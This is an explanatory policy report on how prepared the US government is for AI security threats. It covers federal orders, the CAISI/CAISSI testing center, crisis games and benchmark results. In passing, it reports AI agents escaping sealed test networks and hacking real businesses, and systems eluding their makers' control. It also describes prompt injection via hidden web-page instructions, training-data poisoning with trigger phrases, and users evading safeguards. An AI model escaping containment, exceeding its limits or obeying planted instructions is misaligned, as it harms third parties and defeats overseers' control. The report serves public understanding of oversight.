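# How prepared the US government is for AI security threats, and whether it wants dedicated offices to deal with them

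## What AI security threats are and how Washington assigns responsibility for them

An AI security threat is a harm to national or public security that comes through artificial intelligence. People can use AI to attack others, foreign governments or criminals can steal or corrupt AI models, and AI systems can do damage that nobody told them to do. No single US department handles all of these threats. As of December 2026, about a dozen federal bodies share the work, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks) and a small Commerce Department center that tests AI models. Most of these bodies have their current duties under two documents that President Donald Trump signed in the first week of June 2026.

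A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own to complete a task, such as by running code or using other computers.

### Three kinds of threat

Some AI security threats come from people who use AI to attack. A criminal might have an AI agent break into a hospital's network and copy patient records, or someone with little laboratory training might have a chatbot correct their mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. In both cases the model does what its user wants, and the danger is that it makes a malicious person faster or more skilled.

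Theft and tampering target the model itself. A spy can steal a trained model by copying the file of numbers that makes it up. A cheaper method is distillation, in which a rival sends the model a very large number of questions through its ordinary public service, then trains its own model on the answers. The rival's model gains much of the original's ability without the rival paying for the research. An attacker can also tamper with a model by quietly adding doctored text to its training data, so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase.

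AI agents can also act outside their instructions. Suppose a company has an agent practice hacking on a sealed test network, and the agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into a real business. That business has been hacked even though nobody intended to attack it or stole anything from the company. Reports of this kind drew public attention in 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, described growing public anxiety over out-of-control agents. It also noted that in September Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of systems eluding their makers' control.

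These threats can overlap. Whoever steals a model can use it as a weapon, and a hacker who hides instructions in a web page can turn somebody else's agent against its owner. The threats are still worth distinguishing because they call for different officials. Police and prosecutors deal with attackers, and counterintelligence officers deal with spies. When an agent goes astray by itself, neither group has an obvious culprit to pursue. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. He named the federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, all of which depend on what a person knew or intended.

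### What "AI security" means in the president's memorandum

The other June document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), governs AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It contains the definitions they now use.

"AI security" there means protecting AI systems, from design to deployment, to ensure their "confidentiality, integrity, and availability". In computer security, these terms have long meant that secrets stay secret, nobody alters the system without permission, and it runs when its owner needs it. The protection covers the whole "AI technology stack", from chips and data centers through training data and models to finished applications. "AI incident response" means preparing for, detecting, analyzing, repairing and recovering from degraded performance and lost or leaked data in AI systems.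 The definition covers both deliberate and accidental causes, expressly including "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks".

Both definitions cover harm *to* AI systems, such as theft and tampering. They do not cover attacks that people carry out using AI, because a thief can use a model to break into a hospital's network while the model itself remains confidential, intact and available.

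Both definitions also mostly exclude agents that act outside their instructions. On a generous reading, such agents' actions might count as "technical malfunctions", but the wording ties malfunctions to degraded performance or lost data. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers may perform well and cause its owner no loss, and neither definition covers the stranger.

Trump's memorandum gave the intelligence and defense chiefs 120 days to draw up baseline "AI security practices". The memorandum uses that phrase narrowly to mean protecting the government's AI, which leaves out protecting the public from AI.

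Other passages partly fill this gap. Trump's memorandum requires any AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor what the system does and correct it. This requirement applies to wayward agents that the government uses, but not to those a company runs in its own laboratory. EO 14409 deals with attackers through prosecution and a classified test of how well new models can hack. Neither text mentions biological weapons, though the memorandum provides for a classified annex that may go further.

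### Orders, memoranda, statutes and money

Washington assigns duties to agencies in four main ways, which differ a good deal in how long the duties are likely to last.

An executive order is a numbered, published instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its main advantage is speed. In EO 14409, Trump gave agencies 30 days for most tasks and 60 for the rest. A president can also use an order to set up a new body out of existing staff, but cannot use one to override a law, spend money that Congress has not provided, or create a new power over private companies. Like most orders, EO 14409 closes with a section that requires agencies to carry it out within existing law and available funds, and prevents anyone from going to court to enforce it.

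A president who wants to bind companies therefore has to find a law that already permits it. President Joe Biden did so in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump, by contrast, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models in EO 14409, so companies submit them for review only if they choose to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines. It also notes that the administration had separately used compulsion, requiring the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

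A presidential memorandum binds agencies in much the same way as an executive order. The practical difference is that the government publishes orders in the Federal Register, its official journal, whereas a president can keep a national security memorandum partly or wholly secret. A memorandum also goes to a list of named officials. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, but not to the secretary of commerce, whose department houses the government's center for testing AI models.

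A statute is a law passed by Congress. It can create an office, set its duties, give it power over companies and require it to report publicly, and only another statute can undo these provisions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal systems and critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and banks, has had its own statute since 2018. A president can still weaken such an agency by leaving it without a permanent head or asking Congress to cut its budget. Statutes are also slow to pass, which is a serious drawback when the subject they govern changes every few months.

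An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend money, usually for a year at a time. An executive order can announce a program, but the program still needs funding. EO 14409 provides no new funds, and the Congressional Research Service observed in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for fiscal year 2027 for the clearinghouse on software flaws that it must set up under the order. Congress can also use an appropriation to forbid spending on an office, or to keep funding one that the president would rather not fund.

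An office created by an order is easy to rename or close because another order can do it, without a vote or a hearing. Some presidential directives do last. On 12 June 2026 Trump signed a further memorandum, NSPM-12, on the cybersecurity of national security systems. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, it replaced two earlier directives, one from 2022 and one from 1990. The 1990 directive lasted 36 years because successive presidents left it in place, but Trump could still replace it by signing a new one.

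Changing the government's terminology is easier still. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. By the next afternoon, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, had updated the web page on AI it has kept since 2017, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal cable extended the change to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles.

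The same cable left legal language unchanged. Federal law still defines "artificial intelligence", NSPM-11 uses that definition, and only Congress, not the president, can change it. Similarly, the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name under an executive order since September 2025. An order also doesn't guarantee that agencies will comply. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI".

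### From the 2023 order to June 2026

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 to make the development and use of AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Within days the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, to test advanced models and write guidance for their makers. The institute, which was not created by statute, later signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum, NSM-25, to speed up the government's use of AI and set rules for it. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a public database of AI policy, classes the memorandum as applying mainly to the government rather than private companies.

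Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025. That month he signed another order to "reverse harmful Biden Administration AI policies" and strengthen American dominance in AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science program. The AI Safety Institute, which EO 14110 had prompted, survived the revocation, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security.

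EO 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, aims to harden government and private computer systems against AI-enabled attack and to protect American AI from theft, while keeping regulation light. NSPM-11, which followed on 5 June, aims to get the best commercial models to the military and intelligence agencies faster and to harden those systems against "foreign theft and manipulation" (GovExec, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). It also rescinded NSM-25, so by the second week of June no part of either of Biden's two main AI directives remained in force.

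The Congressional Research Service sees in this sequence an apparent shift from AI safety, which it uses to mean things like aligning models with human values, to AI security, meaning the protection of AI from outside threats. That fits the definitions in NSPM-11. But it also notes that several tasks in EO 14409 resemble tasks in the order that Trump had revoked sixteen months earlier, so the change is not a clean break.

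### Who is responsible for what

Two changes since June affect the division of labor. In September, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still belongs to the Commerce Department, although Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying the news site The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which he charged with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its members have 120 days,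 until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibility should be.

The table lists the main duties formally assigned as of early December 2026. A "covered frontier model" is one that the NSA's director finds to have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold.

| Body | Main duty | Where the duty comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
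| NSA | Decides which models count as covered frontier models; helps companies protect their models from theft | EO 14409; NSPM-11 |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, launched in July as Gold Eagle | EO 14409 |
| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Directs the cyber defense of civilian agencies; helps states, hospitals, banks and utilities obtain defensive tools | EO 14409 |
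| Department of Defense (War) | Defends its own systems; revises its rules on autonomous weapons | EO 14409; NSPM-11 |
| Committee on National Security Systems | Gives priority to the cyber defense of national security systems | EO 14409 |
| Director of national intelligence | Leads the collection and analysis of threats from foreign AI | NSPM-11 |
| Department of Justice | Prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers | EO 14409, under existing criminal law |
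| NIST and CAISSI, in the Department of Commerce | Test models and write guidelines and standards; NIST advises on the review of frontier models | Commerce Department decisions; EO 14409 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Widens hiring of cybersecurity specialists; starts a reserve of outside AI experts | EO 14409; NSPM-11 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal work on AI; reports on risks and on the government's responsibility | President's announcement of 4 October 2026 |

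## How to judge preparedness and political appetite

Most of the duties in the table above are only a few months old, and it is hard to tell from an assigned duty whether anyone can carry it out. Whether the government wants to build something better is a separate question that has to be judged by a different standard.

### The five functions

A government is ready for an AI security threat if it can detect the threat, evaluate it, warn those who need to know, decide what to do, and respond. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a company's test network and starts breaking into firms that supply hospitals. The government has to learn that this is happening and work out what the agent can do and how far it has spread. It has to warn hospitals and senior officials while they can still act. An official with the legal power to act has to decide what to do, such as asking the company to shut the agent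 down or cutting off the computers it runs on. Then people have to carry out that decision and repair the damage.

For each function, the evidence that would settle the matter looks similar to much weaker evidence, which is usually a document.

| Function | Evidence that it works | What only looks like evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Officials learned of an incident early, through their own channels, and not from the news | A hotline or reporting form that nobody has used |
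| Evaluate | Government testers found a danger that the developer had missed or underrated | A signed testing agreement, or a count of models tested |
| Warn | A hospital or utility received a message it could act on, and acted in time | A launch event, or a long list of members |
| Decide | An official with the power to act made a choice within hours or days | A new task force, a published strategy, or a deadline met |
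| Respond | Agencies contained the damage, or did so in a realistic drill | A response plan that nobody has rehearsed |

Deadlines are especially easy to overrate. Outsiders tend to check whether agencies met the ones in EO 14409. Publishing guidance on the thirtieth day shows that an agency can write it within a month, but it is not yet known whether a small hospital can follow it.

Serious plans can also give a misleading impression of preparedness. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the government's register of risks from 2008 to 2020. British preparations did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, which accounted for much of the spread of COVID-19.

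### Three grades and a worked example

Each function can earn one of three grades. "Assigned on paper" means an order, memorandum or law gives an organization the job. "Staffed and funded" means the organization has people doing the work, with the money, equipment and access they need. "Shown to work" means it has done the job in a real event, or in an exercise hard enough that it could have failed.

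The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a similar scheme. Its *High Risk List* (2025) rates 38 troubled areas of government on five criteria: committed leaders, enough people and resources, a plan, independent monitoring, and demonstrated progress. Auditors mark each criterion separately as met, partially met or not met, so an agency with a good plan but no progress gets credit only for the plan.

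The government's early access to new AI models shows how the grades work. In EO 14409, Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement that lets the government use a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get it ahead of general release. The order specifies who designs the arrangement and who decides which models it covers, so the job is assigned on paper, and publishing the arrangement on time would not raise that grade.

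To count as staffed and funded, the arrangement needs testers with security clearances, enough computing power to test a model thoroughly, and companies that have agreed to hand their models over. It also needs enough capacity to keep up with submissions. A team that takes 30 days to examine one model is too small if three companies each submit one in the same month. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, which Rosen and O'Brien compiled on the day Trump signed the order, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time that companies gave them. Bearman also wanted the government to spell out what a company should do about the findings before releasing the model any further.

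The arrangement would be shown to work if government testers found a dangerous ability the developer had missed, and the developer fixed the problem or held the model back before the 30 days ran out. Officials could also check the testers deliberately by training a hidden hacking skill into a test model, giving them the model without mentioning the skill, and seeing whether they find it.

If the testers found the danger but nobody had the power to delay the release, the government would have shown that it can evaluate an AI system, but not that it can decide what to do about it. Averaging the grades would hide this weakness. Mengesha and colleagues looked at scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and judged that some would call on 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated. A gap in any one of those 12 could make the whole response fail.

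### How earlier studies tested federal readiness

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to examine the federal government as a whole. It describes three hypothetical emergencies and considers how officials would find out about each one, who would pass the news upward, and what anyone could then do. In the first, a company lets an AI system take over its AI research and loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In the third, the safeguards on a model that anyone can download soon fail, and the model helps people make biological weapons.

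They found gaps at every stage. Under Biden's 2023 order, a company that noticed an alarming ability outside a formal safety test did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who heard of it might not know whom to call, and a senior official might not see why software that speeds up AI research is a security matter. Once a thief has copied a model, the government cannot get it back.

Their ten recommendations included regular government interviews with company researchers, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors stationed inside AI companies (as in nuclear plants), and emergency drills. They also proposed an AI emergency preparedness office, modeled on the pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19.

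This desk study judged the government's likely response to invented emergencies, so it is more useful for finding jobs that nobody had been assigned than for showing how well anybody did one. It is also out of date, because the reporting rule it called too weak ended with Biden's order.

Later desk studies reached similar conclusions. The Center for a New American Security's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) judged the government by its awareness of AI risks, its speed in making policy and its readiness for incidents. It called the status quo insufficient, mainly because a handful of companies hold most of the expertise. It approved of Trump's AI Action Plan but considered it a high-level blueprint that left open questions about who had the authority to carry it out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* found some capable federal teams, often small and overextended,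 and a hiring system that takes months when a crisis may allow only days.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked at governments and companies generally and found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Better detection would not close this gap, because governments and companies would still have to decide when to respond.

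*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour crisis game that RAND, a research organization with long experience of such games, ran four times in 2025. Players acted as members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

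The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so misidentifying the culprit in the first days could be disastrous. Players also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, but indicated that the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out.

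How much weight this deserves depends on who played. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only one official among its twelve players. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same series, drew on a larger group, with 119 participants in ten games about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' most urgent request was for better biological surveillance and early warning. Games like these are a good way to learn what officials would ask for in the first hours of a crisis, but they can't justify giving any agency the top grade, because no real duty officer had to respond.

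The broadest evidence from insiders is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the survey questioned 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom work or have worked for the US government. Asked where defenses against AI threats fell short, 59 percent named speed of response, 48 percent legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent coordination between government and business. The paper also reports that respondents saw no institutional mechanism for acting on a sign that people were losing control of an AI system. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits. The survey closed just before the first of the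 summer's escapes by AI agents became public, so those escapes cannot explain the respondents' pessimism.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, and several of the donors behind RAND's first set of games share its concern. RAND says its donors don't influence its findings. Still, the claim that the government is unprepared is more convincing when people with other priorities also see a problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* praises the Trump administration's "bold steps" but concludes that the government is "not fully prepared". However, it is mostly about hiring and about using AI, and less about withstanding an attack.

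None of these studies tested actual government institutions. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work, which maps what a competent government would need and leaves the audit of any actual government for later. GAO is an obvious candidate for that audit, since it can ask agencies for records that think tanks never see. But its recent AI reviews have covered other matters. In one, GAO checked whether guidance from the White House budget office covers AI's risks to privacy. Another, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), is about how agencies buy AI.

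### A ladder for measuring appetite

Political appetite is harder to judge, because almost everyone in Washington favors security. A more practical test is whether politicians would create a dedicated office, meaning a body with its own staff and head whose main task is AI security. One way to find out is to rank political acts by how much they demand of the people who take them. From least to most demanding, these acts are a statement, a letter or hearing, a bill, a committee vote, a law, and an appropriation.

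A politician can make a statement with no effort. When Trump launched the AI Action Plan, he said, "We want to have rules, but they have to be smart," which both supporters and opponents of a new office could quote with approval. Letters take slightly more effort. In August 2026, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing on an incident involving its models, but the request didn't commit anyone in Congress to further action. A member can introduce a bill without persuading any colleagues, and only a few percent of bills become law.

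Getting a measure through a committee vote is much harder, because members need a majority and have to agree on wording. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount an example from military AI. Early in 2026, contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Within a few months, members of Congress had introduced three bills that would write limits on such uses into law. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much narrower ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The committee kept the least controversial part; in the survey, 96 percent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

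A law must pass both chambers of Congress and, in practice, usually needs the president's support. Even then, the office it creates may get little or no money, so an appropriation is the strongest sign of political appetite. Members who vote for one have to take the money from something else that they or their colleagues want.

Events in 2023 and 2024 show that the weaker signs of political appetite predict little. Wasil and colleagues pointed to Senate forums on national security and "doomsday scenarios", a Senate hearing on AI oversight, a new House task force, and a bipartisan Senate framework that floated licenses for the largest AI systems. Support seemed to be building, but two years later Trump ruled out such licenses.

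The ladder has two limits. First, it describes Congress better than it describes presidents, who can quickly set up an office by order. Better signs of a president's appetite are whether the office gets a permanent head and whether the next budget request includes money for it. Second, the ladder measures appetite in ordinary times. The pandemic office came after a pandemic, and a disaster involving AI could lead Congress to turn an idea from a hearing into law within months. Hearings and unsuccessful bills may matter more then, because they give lawmakers a text to start from.

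### Judging work that is secret

The government does much of this work in secret, including its benchmarking of models' hacking skills, so an outsider may see an order that gives the NSA a job and then nothing more. An outsider can't tell from the order alone whether the NSA is able to do the job or is doing it well. When the public record stops at an order, the fair grade is "assigned on paper, nothing further shown publicly".

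Secrecy also makes independent checking harder. Bearman noted in Rosen and O'Brien's collection that outside evaluators have no apparent role in the classified benchmarking. A writer for Lawfare, a national security law publication, expects intelligence agencies or the military to step in during an AI crisis if civilian agencies lack the capacity to handle it. The writer thinks these institutions are biased toward secrecy and centralized control.

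Some functions are much harder to hide than others. The government could keep its methods of detecting a threat secret for years, but warnings have to reach hospital technicians and water utility staff, most of whom have no security clearance. If a warning system works, many people should be able to confirm that they were warned. If no such people can be found after a serious incident, that is evidence that the system didn't work. Spending is also hard to hide, at least for civilian agencies, whose appropriations Congress publishes in some detail.

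Insiders' opinions are a partial check on the other evidence. The officials in the survey and in RAND's games could not reveal classified programs, and many would not have known of them. But the players in Smith and colleagues' games included former deputy secretaries and other senior appointees, the sort of people who would have to use a response plan. A good plan that such people have never heard of would be of limited use in the first hours of a crisis.

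## The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests what new AI models can do, including whether they could help someone attack the country. Of the five functions, it mostly performs evaluation. Its work is easier to judge than that of the agencies that test models in secret, because it has published some of its results along with its methods.

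CAISI is part of NIST and, like NIST, has no power to regulate. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. Its staff test models and write guidance on testing, and Lutnick has made it the companies' main point of contact in government for tests and research on commercial AI.

### Agreements with AI companies

The center therefore relies on voluntary agreements with companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

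Like the first two agreements, the new ones cover models before and after release. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The public version of a chatbot refuses most requests to write malicious software, so testing it would mainly show how often it refuses rather than how well it could write the software. That ability matters because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen copy, and users often find wordings that get around them. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the center convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

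By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is good evidence that companies cooperate, but it does not show whether the tests found dangers the companies had missed.

Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported this in July in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that the center was still testing models as it always had.

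### How the center tests a model

Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Running the same benchmark on many models makes their results easy to compare. But seemingly minor choices, such as how much text a model may generate while working on a task, can change its score a good deal. The center drafted guidance on these choices early in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the draft, describes consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge".

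DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the center and released on 28 October 2026, has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. The answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A typical model answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

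The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. The partnership is a sensible way for a small center to get more done, but it has been slow. Scale and the center announced it in February 2025, and their first benchmark, DualChem, took another 20 months. Scale says it could build similar tests for any subject the government cares about, though it sells testing services and would benefit from the work.

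A chemistry benchmark can show that a model gives correct answers, but not whether a novice could use them. An uplift study tests this by comparing how two groups perform the same task when only one may use the model. On 24 November the center published draft guidance on measuring uplift, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guidance will remain a draft at least until the comment period ends on 22 February 2027.

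### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center's most detailed public evaluation of 2026 is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it. The center, then still called CAISI, tested the model in April to measure how far the best Chinese models were behind the best American ones. It published the results on 1 May.

CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved on six of the nine.

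| Benchmark | Task | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
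| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek came close to the American models on the last three benchmarks and fell far behind on the first three, which its developer's technical report did not include. Two of those three, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, use tasks that are not public, so a developer has little chance to train on them. By the developer's figures, DeepSeek was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The center found it closer to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The center also reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly.

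To get from separate scores to a single lag in months, the center borrowed a method that psychologists use to grade exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and the center converts the abilities to a scale on which each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where DeepSeek has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The center plotted such scores for 35 models against their release dates and found that the Chinese frontier tended to trail the American one by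 roughly eight months.

The lag is useful for security planning because it is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before a new hacking skill becomes freely available. An American company that finds its newest model is alarmingly good at hacking can restrict access, but nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek also cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, with differences ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

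The eight-month lag is an average across five fields, which the center weighted equally. Hacking matters much more than competition mathematics for the risk of attacks on hospitals, but the hacking score is one of the less reliable in the evaluation because the center estimated DeepSeek's result from a subset of the challenges. The lag may also have changed since May. In an August letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited experts who put it at only three to six months.

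The DeepSeek evaluation measured the model's skill, not whether it would refuse to help an attacker. In July, the center and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. They found that the safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop tools for breaking into computers or from attempting offensive operations. The finding came out in the month of the model's release, early enough for businesses to consider it before adopting Kimi K3. On this evidence, the center can test public models quickly and well. Under Trump, it has published nothing comparable on its tests of unreleased American models, the ones that early access is meant to cover.

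### Standards for AI agents

In February 2026 the center began an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST says the initiative should ensure that people can adopt agents with confidence, and that agents "can function securely on behalf of" their users and work with other systems. For example, if an agent books travel for a company, the airline's computer needs a way to confirm whom the agent represents and how much it may spend. The agent also has to ignore hidden instructions on a web page to send the company's card number elsewhere. If every developer solves these problems differently, customers can't easily tell which agents are safe.

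NIST's standards are normally voluntary, so their effect depends on whether developers and buyers adopt them. They also suit ordinary commercial use better than the 2026 escapes from companies' test networks. The center addressed those escapes more directly in October, when it joined NSA and CISA in issuing a guide to preparing for and handling incidents during model training and testing (NSA, 2026). This was a fairly quick response to the summer's events, but companies can choose whether to follow the guide.

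### A small budget

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. Transformer gives a higher figure for 2026, about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the center is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. By Transformer's count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. These figures are approximate, but both outlets' numbers imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

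The British institute therefore has both more employees and more money per employee. But the comparison does not cover all government spending on AI testing, because the center's budget excludes the NSA's own classified tests of models' hacking skills.

Unlike budgets, the reports that companies publish with new models give some evidence of which institute does better work. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered and none that the American center did. Companies may leave out findings that the center gave them in confidence. Still, the British institute has a public record of finding flaws in leading American models before or around their release, and the American center has not matched it.

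People who think the center is underfunded also compare it with the Genesis Mission, the federal program for using AI in science. The program's funding is said to be more than $5 billion, about 500 times the center's annual budget, but that figure is unconfirmed and might cover several years. If it is right, it would suggest that the administration is willing to spend heavily on AI when the aim is scientific progress. It would not show that the center needs a similar sum, because equipping laboratories costs far more than employing a team of testers.

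Testing models for dangers is only part of NIST's work on AI. NIST also takes part in the Genesis Mission, and in August it announced two efforts for the program that it would carry out through its Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure (NIST, 2026). *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a program NIST started a month earlier to compare AI models in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

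### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the center's director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was then in open conflict with the Pentagon.

Chris Fall took over that month and resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out too, but the public evidence for this is much weaker than for Burns. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only three weeks earlier, also became the center's acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks, but the center still had none in early November.

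ABC News reports that other staff have left too, but doesn't say how many. The center kept some very strong people, including Paul Christiano, who was its head of AI safety in July and once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Transformer described the center's technical talent as among the best in Washington. Testing can continue for a while under an acting head, but one with another full-time job will find it harder to argue for a larger budget or tell a cabinet secretary that a popular model is dangerous.

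### The halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed EO 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the center because of national security concerns. The center had to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. EO 14409 had assigned the assessment of models' hacking skills to a classified process in which the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

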